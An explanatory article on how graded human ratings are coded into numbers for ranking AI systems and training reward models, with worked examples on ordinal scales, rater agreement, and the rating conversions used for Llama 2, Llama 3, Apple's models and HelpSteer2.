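# How graded human ratings become training targets and rankings for AI systems

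## What a graded rating records and what must be assumed to use it

Developers of AI systems ask people to judge outputs such as translations, summaries and chatbot replies, because for many tasks no formula separates a good answer from a poor one. They use the recorded judgments to train a model towards some outputs and away from others, and to evaluate which of several systems performs best. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The evaluator runs a model on a fixed set of prompts, gives each output a binary or ordinal score, and aggregates the scores into a summary figure.

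Many of the verdicts are graded ratings, which are judgements on a scale with more than two ordered levels, such as "4 out of 5", "slightly better" or "moderately harmful". Training algorithms and averages need numbers, so somebody has to decide which number to assign to each grade. This decision is easy to miss when the grade already looks like a number. The resulting model or ranking depends on the outputs that people judged, the numbers assigned to the grades, who the raters were and how the form presented the question.

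Graded ratings come in two formats. In a pointwise rating, the rater grades one output on its own. In one of the pointwise datasets that Howcroft and Rieser (2021) use in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, expert annotators graded the fluency of generated texts from 1, "not fluent at all", to 5, "very fluent". In a graded comparison, the rater sees two outputs and records which is better and by how much. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better" as a typical set of labels. These four labels in each direction, plus a tie in the middle, make nine ordered levels.

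### Order and distance

An ordinal scale has levels in a known order at unknown distances. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in number also mean equal differences in the thing measured. Howcroft and Rieser use a six-point fluency scale as an illustration. Annotators choose among ordered labels, so the grades are ordinal. Treating them as interval data further assumes that the step from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" is exactly as large as the step from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent", which the annotators' choices don't establish.

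The psychologist S. S. Stevens based his classification of scales on this point. Length can be measured in inches or centimetres, and neither is more correct. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) attributes to him the argument that an analyst should therefore use only statistics that are invariant when one legitimate coding replaces another. For an ordinal scale, any coding that keeps the levels in order is legitimate. Such recoding does not change which level is the median or the share of outputs at level 4 or above, but it can change comparisons of means. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes his view that an ordinary average requires "more than an ordinal assignment of numerals".

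Which of two systems has the higher mean rating can depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. Suppose raters grade two systems on five levels. System A always gets level 3, and system B gets levels 2 and 5 equally often. If the levels are coded 1 to 5, B leads by 3.5 to 3. If the same grades are coded 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7 instead, the levels keep their order, but A's mean is now 5 and B's is (1 + 7)/2 = 4, so A leads.

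To see when this can happen, write the code of level k as c(k) and build the mean up from the bottom of the scale. An output at level 3 collects the code of level 1, then the step up to level 2, then the step up to level 3. Over many outputs this gives

mean = c(1) + the sum over k ≥ 2 of [c(k) − c(k−1)] × P(grade ≥ k).

The difference between two systems' means is therefore a sum over the steps between levels, with each step's size multiplied by the difference in the shares of outputs that reach the step's upper level. All of A's outputs reach level 3 but only half of B's do, which adds half of the step from 2 to 3 to A's side. Half of B's outputs reach levels 4 and 5 but none of A's do, which adds half of the distance from 3 to 5 to B's side. A leads exactly when the step from 2 to 3 is larger than the distance from 3 to 5. These lengths are 1 and 2 on the codes 1 to 5, so B leads, and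 4 and 2 on the second coding, so A leads.

One system's mean grade stays above another's under every increasing recoding exactly when its distribution of grades stochastically dominates the other's. This means that its share of grades at level k or above is at least as large as the other's at every k, and strictly larger at some k. If dominance holds, every nonzero term in the sum has the same sign, whatever the codes. If neither of two different distributions dominates the other, each system has at least one step in its favour, and an analyst can put either system ahead by making the gap between the codes at that step wide enough.

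A table of cumulative shares is enough to check whether one system's ratings dominate another's. Where they do, the numbers assigned to the grades can't change which system ranks higher, though they still affect the size of its lead. In a ranking of many systems, dominance will usually hold for some pairs but not others, so part of the ranking depends only on the grades and the rest also depends on the numbers assigned to them.

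Averaging grades can be justified without assuming an interval scale if a developer chooses the numerical codes to express how much each grade matters. For example, the codes can make one dangerous answer outweigh ten mediocre ones. The mean then reflects the developer's priorities. This justification requires that someone chose the codes for a reason and is willing to argue for them, so it does not cover using 1 to 5 just because those numbers were on the form.

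### Grades as cuts on a continuous scale

Statisticians have an alternative that needs no codes at all. Suppose that every output has a score s on a continuous scale of quality, and that a rater who reads it forms an impression equal to s plus random noise. Thresholds t(1) < t(2) < … cut the scale into intervals, and the rater reports the level whose interval contains the impression. Five levels need four thresholds. The rater reports level k or lower when s + noise ≤ t(k), in other words when the noise is at most t(k) − s. If F(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x, then

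P(grade ≤ k) = F(t(k) − s),

and the probability of level k itself is F(t(k) − s) − F(t(k−1) − s), where F counts as 0 below the lowest level and as 1 at the highest.

The remaining choice is the shape of the noise. Logistic noise, with F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), gives the ordered logit. Standard normal noise, with F equal to the normal cumulative distribution Φ, gives the ordered probit, the version in Jackman, in *Models for Ordered Outcomes*. Take thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 and an output with score 1. The ordered logit gives:

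| Level k | Threshold t(k) | t(k) − 1 | P(grade ≤ k) | P(grade = k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.182 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.354 |
| 5 | none | none | 1 | 0.269 |

A 4 is the most likely grade, at about 35 per cent, and about one rating in twenty is a 1 even though the output is the same. Normal noise with the same standard deviation, about 1.81, gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.16, 0.19, 0.32 and 0.29 for grades 1 to 5, so the choice between the two noise distributions makes little difference here.

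In practice the analyst knows the grades and has to estimate the scores and thresholds, usually by choosing the values that make the observed grades as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the sum of −log P(observed grade). An observed 4 in the example adds −log 0.354, or about 1.04, to this sum, and an observed 1 adds about 3.05, so a run of 1s would pull the estimated score down. The calculation uses only the interval into which each grade falls, so relabelling the levels 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 would not change the result.

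McCullagh (1980) set out the general class of these models and considered them attractive because they describe how whole distributions of grades shift up or down, which removes the need to assign scores to the levels. His proportional odds model is another name for the ordered logit. With logistic noise, the odds of a grade at or below k are e^(t(k) − s), so one extra unit of score divides those odds by e, about 2.72, at every level. As *Order Matters* notes, this property makes the grade distributions stochastically ordered. If the model holds, an output with a higher score therefore dominates one with a lower score, and by the recoding rule even a crude average on the codes 1 to 5 will put the two in the right order, given enough ratings.

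Mean grades do not preserve the distances between scores. With the thresholds above, outputs with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 have mean grades of 3.00, 3.66, 4.22 and 4.62. Each one-point gain in score adds less to the mean grade (0.66, then 0.56, then 0.40) because grades cannot exceed the top level. A developer who compares last year's improvement with this year's on mean grades would see progress slow down even if scores had risen by the same amount in both years.

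The model assumes that everything that matters lies on one dimension. Giving one score each to an accurate but rude reply and a polite but wrong one presupposes that all raters weigh accuracy against politeness in the same way. The model also assumes that all raters and items share one set of thresholds. Suppose a strict rater's thresholds are all one unit higher than a lenient rater's. The strict rater then grades an output with score 1 with the same probabilities as the lenient rater grades an output with score 0, namely 0.12, 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.12 across the five levels. If each rater sees different outputs, an analyst cannot tell a strict rater from a poor output. If they grade some of the same outputs, the analyst can estimate a shift for each rater, as Howcroft and Rieser do with a term for people who grade high or low overall. A constant shift cannot account for a rater who avoids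 the ends of the scale, and whose thresholds are therefore further apart, or for one who considers some kinds of harm more serious than other raters do. Thresholds may also differ between items, since "moderately harmful" may begin at one point for medical advice and at another for a joke.

### When the spreads differ

The simple form of the model also assumes that the noise has the same spread everywhere, and much of the damage from averaging appears when that assumption fails. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert", the name for the answer scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model, which treats the codes as measurements. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) also call the practice common, even though psychologists widely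 recognise that such data are not metric.

A graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* plots the mean grade against the mean and standard deviation of the underlying variable, and shows three kinds of error that can arise from comparing mean grades. Two groups with equal underlying means can have very different mean grades (a false alarm), two groups with quite different underlying means can have the same mean grade (a miss), and the group with the higher underlying mean can have the lower mean grade (an inversion). A t test and an ordered probit put one pair of films in opposite orders based on the same star ratings. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging over several ordinal questions does not help, and that an analyst who uses only metric models has no sure way to detect the problem.

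With the thresholds from the earlier example, mean grades can reverse the order of two systems on the underlying scale. Suppose the impressions made by system C's outputs are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and those made by system D's outputs are normally distributed with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 3. D is better on the underlying scale, but when grades are coded 1 to 5, C's mean grade is 3.86 and D's is 3.69. D's best outputs can receive no more than a 5, while its worst fall to 1. AI systems can easily differ in spread because, as Kher and colleagues stress, the same prompt may produce different outputs on repeated runs, and some systems are more erratic than others.

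The underlying means are not necessarily more correct than the mean grades. About 43 per cent of D's grades are 5s, against 2 per cent of C's, but D also gets a 1 about 12 per cent of the time and C almost never does, so neither distribution dominates the other. The ordered probit still ranks D higher because it assumes that impressions are normally distributed on the underlying scale and treats distances on that scale as meaningful. If the lower part of the scale were stretched, C might have the higher underlying mean as well as the higher mean grade. When the spreads differ, the threshold model replaces an assumption about the numerical codes for the grades with one about the shape of the noise. This is an improvement to the extent that the analyst can check the fitted model's predictions against the observed grades, but the order of the grades alone still does not determine distances on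 the underlying scale.

In evaluations of generated text, the more common problem with treating ratings as interval data is lost sensitivity. Howcroft and Rieser cite a review in which up to 84 per cent of recent papers in the field interpreted Likert scales this way. They fitted ordered probit models to existing ratings, used them to simulate experiments with a known difference between two systems, and counted how often each kind of analysis detected it. The ordinal analysis did better at every effect size. With 50 items it was roughly as sensitive as a linear analysis with 100, and its advantage was largest where differences were small and ratings noisy. The comparison favours the ordinal analysis somewhat, since a threshold model generated the simulated ratings, and real ratings may not fit such a model as well. Still, most of the differences they estimated between real systems were smaller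 than the average distance between neighbouring thresholds, the range where the choice of analysis matters.

### Agreement between raters

Reports on human ratings often include a coefficient of agreement, and it is tempting to read a high value as a sign that the numbers are sound. Krippendorff's alpha is one such coefficient:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

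Observed disagreement is the average distance between two grades that different people gave to the same output. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two grades from the whole pool, regardless of output. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The analyst chooses how to measure distance. The interval version squares the difference between the grades' numeric codes, and the ordinal version counts how many ratings lie between the two grades.

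Weighted kappa has the same structure for two raters, and estimates chance disagreement from how often each rater uses each level. Unweighted kappa treats ratings of 1 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 4 and 5. The weighted form penalises each disagreement by the number of levels between the two grades or, very commonly, by the square of that number.

In both coefficients, the analyst chooses the distances between levels. Suppose one rater gives four outputs the grades 1, 2, 3, 5 and another gives them 1, 3, 2, 5. With squared weights on the codes 1 to 5, the average squared difference is 0.5, compared with 4.375 expected by chance, and weighted kappa is 0.89. If the five levels are instead coded 0, 1, 5, 6, 7, the same grades give a weighted kappa of 0.51, because the raters disagree only between grades 2 and 3, where the new codes have the largest gap between adjacent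 levels.

If the two raters had agreed on every output, the observed disagreement would be zero and the coefficient would be 1 under both codings. Perfect agreement is therefore compatible with any spacing of the levels. Raters with the same training and guidelines may well share a set of thresholds, and they will then agree closely no matter how unevenly those thresholds are spaced. High agreement is evidence that raters apply the levels alike, but not that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5.

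A low coefficient can reflect differences in strictness, carelessness, or real differences of view about what makes an output good, and these call for different remedies. If one rater gives four outputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a stricter rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they rank the outputs identically, yet weighted kappa with squared weights is only 0.71. The coefficient also depends on which outputs are rated. A set that ranges from gibberish to excellent prose raises the disagreement expected by chance, which raises the coefficient even if the raters are no more careful.

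### From comparisons to reward scores

The coding problem also arises in training, in a different form. A reward model learns from human judgements to score outputs, and developers usually use its scores to train a language model further. They commonly train the reward model on comparisons between two outputs, which avoids some of the problems caused by strict and lenient raters, because a strict rater judges both outputs strictly.

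To get from comparisons to scores they generally use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace it back to the ranking of sports teams. Each competitor i has a positive strength u(i), and i beats j with probability u(i)/(u(i) + u(j)). Write r for the logarithm of u, and this becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

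If two sides have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the leader's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

For a reward model the competitors are responses to a prompt, and the loss on one comparison is

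−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)).

If the model scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model is the threshold model applied to the difference between two scores, with two levels and one threshold at zero. The distances between its scores therefore depend on how consistently people choose. If nearly everyone prefers one response, the gap is large, and if opinion splits 55 to 45, it is small, however strongly each person feels. This consistency is easy to observe when ranking whole chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each model. In reward modelling, a response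 is typically compared with only one other, once. The network has to infer consistency from similar texts elsewhere in the data, and the distances it learns depend on that inference.

Sun and colleagues argue that the distances may not matter much. A reward model used to find the best response needs only to put responses in the right order, and any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves that order. This is correct for picking the best of several candidates for one prompt. It is less safe when training maximises an average reward over many prompts while holding the model close to its starting point, as is common. Training then trades a gain on one prompt against a loss on another, and the order of two averages can depend on the distances, as it did for systems A and B.

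The basic loss also does not use the grade. A response marked "significantly better" and one marked "negligibly better" each count as one win, with the same loss for the same difference in scores. Afsharrad and colleagues object that this discards much of what the annotator recorded. To use the grade, a developer has to decide how much more "significantly better" should count than "negligibly better".

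## Llama 2 and the hand-set value of "significantly better"

Meta had to make this decision for Llama 2, a family of language models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model and had to pick the better response. They marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

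As the models improved, annotators found it harder to choose between two good responses, so the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell.

### A margin in the loss

Meta kept the Bradley-Terry loss and subtracted a margin from the difference in scores. Write d for r(preferred) − r(other), and m for the margin that belongs to the grade. The loss on one comparison becomes

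−log σ(d − m).

With a margin of 3, the preferred response has to lead by 3 points before the loss falls to 0.69, the loss for a tie with no margin. Meta tried a small and a large set of margins for the helpfulness model and measured how often the model gave the preferred response the higher score on held-out comparisons. The table gives these accuracies in per cent and lists the margins from the strongest grade to the weakest.

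| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Tripling the margins changed average accuracy by a tenth of a point, so their exact size hardly mattered for accuracy. Adding a margin raised it by about half a point, though the paper gives no error bars. The gain was largest on "significantly better" pairs, at 1.6 points with the large margins. Meta argued that accuracy on such clearly different responses matters most for improving the chatbot.

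Even a real gain of this size may not come from the information in the grades. *ResponseRank* (2025) presents a method for training reward models on the strength of preferences, and also tests a version with entirely random strengths. This version still beat the main Bradley-Terry baseline on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, but not on RewardBench, a separate benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The random strengths may have helped by limiting overfitting, since the baseline was trained for three passes over the data and two passes gave better results on the held-out comparisons. Meta trained for only one pass, which makes this explanation less likely for Llama 2. But its test pairs came from the same collection as its training pairs, and its table has no row for shuffled grades.

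Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but the margin also changed how far apart the scores were. Meta plotted the scores and found that the margin pushed them towards two extremes, and that a larger margin pushed them further. Meta warned that reinforcement learning algorithms, which use the scores to train the language model, can be sensitive to this kind of shift.

A margin widens the differences between scores. Suppose a reward model cannot tell the pairs in some group apart, so it gives them all the same score difference, d. Annotators call the first response "significantly better" in 90 per cent of the pairs and the second "significantly better" in the other 10 per cent. Training with the basic loss gives a difference of 2.2, where σ(d) = 0.9. Training with a margin of 3 gives 5.1, so a system trained on the scores would be trained on a gap more than twice as wide from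 the same annotator choices.

### What Meta did with the four levels of Llama 3

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that the training of Llama 3 treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded pairs with lower grades. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), supports this. Annotators again chose among four levels, with "marginally better" now the lowest. Meta used only pairs with one of the top two grades, both for the reward model and for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without using reward scores. It also dropped the margin, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling", so the same loss function applied to both grades.

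The paper does not give figures for the diminishing improvements, but the explanation is plausible. A reward model already learns from similar pairs how consistently people choose, so strength labels mainly reduce the number of pairs it needs. In *ResponseRank*'s experiments, a version that took strength from annotator agreement matched the Bradley-Terry model's final RewardBench performance with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. That reduction matters less to a company with well over a million comparisons.

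Llama 3's treatment of the four grades is also a hand-set conversion, with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Liu and colleagues object that discarding pairs wastes samples that annotators spent time on, and that merging levels loses information. It is hard to say how much Meta lost. In the Llama 2 table, the reward model picks the preferred response only about 60 per cent of the time for "slightly better" and 55 per cent for the lowest grade. Annotators also agreed less on close pairs, so a discarded comparison was probably less informative than one Meta kept. But if close pairs become more common as models improve, as they did for Llama 2, the same rule discards a larger share of the data with every round.

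Meta partly made up for this with an editing step. For some prompts, annotators improved the response they preferred, either by editing it directly or by prompting the model with feedback. The edited version ranked above the preferred response, which ranked above the rejected one. This gives the reward model more comparisons with a clear direction, without requiring a grade.

Meta had also collapsed grades when it evaluated Llama 2 against other chatbots. Three annotators judged each pair of responses on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Meta reported the results as wins, ties and losses.

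### Two alternatives to the margin

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by the strength of the preference instead. Their weights w are 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the top grade in their data. The scaled loss is

−w log σ(d).

Weighting can be understood as repeated sampling, where a pair with weight 3 affects training as if it appeared three times in the dataset. Using a weight instead of a margin avoids assuming how far apart the two scores should be.

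Apple used a soft label, which is a training target between 0 and 1, for its 2024 models. Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, set a target probability p for each of four grades: 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". The loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

If p were 1, the second term would be zero, leaving the basic loss. When p is below 1, the second term penalises the model for assigning too high a probability to the preferred response being better.

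Apple's annotators also graded each response on its own, recording, for example, whether it had a major truthfulness issue, a minor one or none. The reward model learned to predict these ratings as separate categories alongside its main score, so Apple did not have to assign numbers to them. Gunter and colleagues found that this improved accuracy.

The next table compares the losses for one pair with the top grade, using Meta's larger margin. The gradient is the rate at which the loss falls as d grows, and it determines how strongly the comparison pushes the two scores apart. A negative value means training pushes them back together.

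| Conversion | Value for the top grade | Gradient | Loss at d = 1 | Gradient at d = 1 | Gradient at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loss | none | 1 − σ(d) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin | m = 3 | 1 − σ(d − 3) | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Scaled loss | w = 3 | 3 × (1 − σ(d)) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Soft label | p = 0.95 | 0.95 − σ(d) | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

The reasons to prefer one conversion over another lie in how the gradient changes with d and how it differs between grades, not in the sizes of the losses. Doubling the loss on every pair has much the same effect as taking larger training steps, and a developer can adjust the step size separately.

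At a difference of 1, the margin loss and the scaled loss push the scores apart about equally hard. At 4, the gradient of the scaled loss is almost zero, while that of the margin loss is still as large as the basic loss's gradient at 1. For a single pair, both losses keep falling towards zero as d grows. Only the soft-label loss is lowest at a finite difference, where σ(d) = p. This gives d = log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2.94 for p = 0.95.

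Apple's other three grades have targets of 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The probabilities go up in equal steps of 0.10, but the steps between the reward targets are 0.48, 0.64 and 1.21, so the top step is two and a half times as large as the bottom one. This spacing comes from the choice of round probabilities, not from the annotators. Gunter and colleagues treat the probabilities as a hyperparameter, a setting that developers fix before training.

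The three conversions also differ in how much more weight they give a strong preference than a weak one. With the scaled loss, the gradient for "significantly better" is always three times the gradient for "slightly better". With the large margins, the ratio is 1.3 when the two scores are equal and 1.8 at a difference of 1. With Apple's soft labels, it rises from 1.8 to about 12 over the same range, because at a difference of 1 the "slightly better" pair has almost reached its target and hardly affects training.

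These differences can decide which response comes out ahead when raters disagree. Suppose five annotators judge the same pair, and a developer trains on each judgement separately. Three annotators call the first response "slightly better", and two call the second "significantly better". The total loss is lowest at these scores:

| Conversion | Response with the higher score | Lead |
|---|---|---|
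| Basic loss | first | 0.41 |
| Large margins | first | 0.40 |
| Soft label | second | 0.12 |
| Scaled loss | second | 0.69 |

With the scaled loss, the two strong preferences have a total weight of 6 against 3 for the three weak ones. With the margin, the gradient from one comparison cannot exceed 1, however large m is, so a strong preference has little power to outweigh several weak ones. By choosing a loss function, the developer decides how to combine opinions, including whether two people with strong preferences should prevail over three with weak ones.

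### Numbers without a model of the rater

Afsharrad and colleagues object to all three conversions because none starts from a model of how a person arrives at a grade. Without such a model, they argue, a developer has no principled way to decide whether a strong preference should have twice or three times the gradient of a weak one. The developer must also retune the numbers whenever the number or definition of the levels changes.

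The objection is slightly too sweeping when applied to the margin. In an ordered logit whose highest threshold is at 3, the probability of the top grade is σ(d − 3), so Meta's larger margin gives the ordered logit loss for "significantly better". For the lower grades, σ(d − m) is the probability of that grade or a higher one, so the margin loss treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better" and never penalises the model for putting such a pair too far apart. The soft label could also be interpreted as the share of people who would prefer the response. But somebody still picked the thresholds or shares by hand, even though the grades contain evidence about where the thresholds lie. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the thresholds during training.

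Hand-set conversions do often work, and they are simple to implement because each changes only one term in an existing loss and adds no parameters to train. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on each of two datasets, and a hand-set loss had the best average on RewardBench in three of the six cases. One of the datasets, HelpSteer3, dates from 2025 and has seven levels of preference, so researchers still had to decide how to convert such grades after Meta dropped its margin.

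The same results give little support to using any one conversion by default. Gunter and colleagues report that the soft label worked better than Llama 2's margin for Apple, but they give no figures. Afsharrad and colleagues tested six cases, and the margin beat the soft label in four. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, the soft label led by 0.807 to 0.768 with the language model Zephyr but trailed by 0.694 to 0.749 with Mistral. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels on ambiguous pairs did not help the reward model distinguish similar responses, while a margin helped slightly. The final method combined the two. Which conversion works better can change with the language model even when the grades stay the same, so a developer who wants to use hand-set numbers has to compare them on their own model and data.

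## HelpSteer2 and the same outputs judged in two formats

Hand-set margins, weights and soft labels all start from graded comparisons. A developer can also ask for pointwise ratings, and the choice of format may change which response counts as better before anyone assigns a number to a grade. NVIDIA collected both kinds of judgement on the same prompts and responses. It released the ratings in 2024 as the HelpSteer2 dataset and the comparisons later that year as HelpSteer2-Preference.

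### Two sets of grades for one pair

HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Annotators graded every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024) define each level in words. For helpfulness, a 4 is completely aligned with the spirit of the prompt, a 3 leaves some room for improvement, a 2 misses the overall goal in some way, a 1 is still usable "in a small way", and a 0 is no use at all. Three to five people graded each response. NVIDIA dropped outlying grades, averaged the rest and rounded the result to a whole number.

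After grading both responses, the annotators compared them. They could call either one "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or say that neither was valid. NVIDIA coded the preferences from −3 to 3 and left out zero, which would have meant a tie, so that annotators would look harder for small differences.

Wang and colleagues then filtered the comparisons, keeping the three most similar grades for each pair. They discarded pairs whose three codes spanned more than two points, about 10 per cent of the total. They then averaged the codes for each remaining pair, rounded the result, and discarded pairs whose average rounded to zero, about 22 per cent of the rest. This left 7,118 pairs.

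Together, the two rules leave only pairs in which the annotators whose grades NVIDIA kept all preferred the same response. The scale has no zero, so −1 and 1 are two points apart, and the only mixed verdicts that pass the first rule consist of −1s and 1s. These all round to zero, so the second rule removes them. Weighted kappa with squared weights rose from 0.489 on the raw comparisons to 0.878 on the filtered ones, but much of that rise comes from selecting grades that agree.

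The filter also removes some disagreements before training begins. Suppose again that three annotators call the first response "slightly better" and two give the second the top grade. With the scaled loss, the two strong preferences outweighed the three weak ones. NVIDIA's rule keeps the three weak preferences because they are the most similar, and drops the two strong ones.

Ratings and comparisons mostly agree. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlates at 0.90 with the grade of the comparison. This is probably higher than it would be for independent judgements, because the same annotators compared the responses just after rating them. About 27 per cent of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, but annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of these, or roughly 12 per cent of all pairs. In another 7 per cent of all pairs, the ratings differed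 but the comparisons averaged out to no preference.

One of two responses rated 3 can be clearly better than the other because level 3 covers a range of quality. In the threshold model, both responses lie between the same two cut-points, but a comparison can still show which is higher. Rounding the average grade widens the range further. Grades of 3, 3 and 2 average 2.67, and grades of 3, 3 and 4 average 3.33, but both round to 3.

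Under the comparison guidelines, annotators could also choose a response for reasons that have little to do with helpfulness. They were told to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to pick the shorter response if two were otherwise tied. Some of the 45.5 per cent may come from this tie-break rather than from a finer sense of which response helps more.

### Regression on the rating

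A regression reward model learns to predict the rating itself. NVIDIA took the language model Llama 3.1 70B and added a layer that turns the network's representation of a finished response into a score r. If annotators gave the response the grade g, the loss is

(r − g)².

For a response graded 4, a prediction of 3 gives a loss of 1 and a prediction of 2 gives a loss of 4. Over many similar responses with different grades, the loss is lowest when the prediction r equals their average grade.

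Regression on these scores assumes that the levels are equally spaced, so an error of one level is penalized equally anywhere on the scale. The wording of the levels, however, suggests that the gaps differ. Going from 4 to 3 means that a good answer could be a little better, while going from 3 to 2 means that the answer misses the point of the question. Because the regression targets are averages, the numbers assigned to the levels can affect which of two types of response gets the higher target, as they did for systems A and B. A system trained on the scores would learn to prefer the type with the higher target.

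Squared error also treats equal grades as equal quality. For two responses graded 3, the combined loss (r(1) − 3)² + (r(2) − 3)² is lowest when both scores are 3. If the model scores them 3.3 and 2.8, the loss is 0.13 and training pushes both scores back toward 3, even if the first response really is better. The model can still learn from the rest of the data to separate such responses. If detailed answers get a 4 more often than vague ones, it will tend to score a detailed answer graded 3 above a vague one with the same grade, although training on that pair pulls slightly against this.

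In return, the scores keep the meaning of the grades. A developer can discard all training examples that score below 3, for instance. A Bradley-Terry model's scores have no such cut-off. NVIDIA's best Bradley-Terry model gave responses in a benchmark scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one.

### The results of 2024

That benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), tests reward models on chat, reasoning and safety. It has 2,985 pairs of responses, and its overall score is the mean of four category scores. Wang and colleagues trained regression models on the ratings and Bradley-Terry models on the comparisons. They trained each Bradley-Terry version twice, first from the language model itself and then from the regression model for helpfulness.

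| Data and loss | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes, regression | 92.4 | – |
| Helpfulness ratings only, regression | 93.0 | – |
| Comparisons, basic loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Pairs derived from ratings, scaled loss | – | 92.9 |

Regression scored 93.0 and the scaled loss 92.7, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little, provided the loss uses the strength of the preference. The figures are compatible with this but too imprecise to distinguish models this close. If RewardBench were a single random sample of tasks, an accuracy of 93 per cent would have a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also tried three learning rates for each model, tested several checkpoints from each run and reported the highest RewardBench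 score, which inflates all the figures a little. When they retrained the 93.7 model without 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, it scored 93.3.

The scaled loss beat the basic loss by a larger margin, 1.2 points, when both started from the plain language model. It did better on difficult chat tasks (83.5 against 80.3) and safety (93.2 against 90.5), but worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9).

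Filtering the annotators' grades affected the result about as much as the choice of how to code them. When Wang and colleagues put back the 10 per cent of pairs whose grades were widely spread, the combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used every annotator's grade instead of the three most similar, it fell to 92.3.

The last row of the table is evidence that the combined model's 93.7 did not come from the extra training alone. Wang and colleagues turned the helpfulness ratings into pairs by treating the higher-rated response as preferred, then trained the regression model further on these pairs. It scored 92.9, no better than before, while training on the collected comparisons raised it to 93.7. However, the regression model had already been trained on the same ratings, so this experiment cannot show how useful derived pairs are to a model that has not.

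In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization, then had a GPT-4 model compare the results with a reference system's answers. Training on the derived pairs gave the lowest score on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the original model scored 38.1, compared with 40.4 after training on the collected comparisons and 32.6 after training on the derived pairs. On Arena Hard, the score fell from 55.7 to 52.8 with the collected comparisons and to 47.7 with the derived pairs.

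### Reward benchmarks since then

At the start of October 2024, an extrapolated version of the combined model led more than 140 reward models on RewardBench with a score of 94.1. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) soon cast doubt on the value of that lead by reporting a negative correlation, among top reward models, between RewardBench score and the quality of the language models trained with them.

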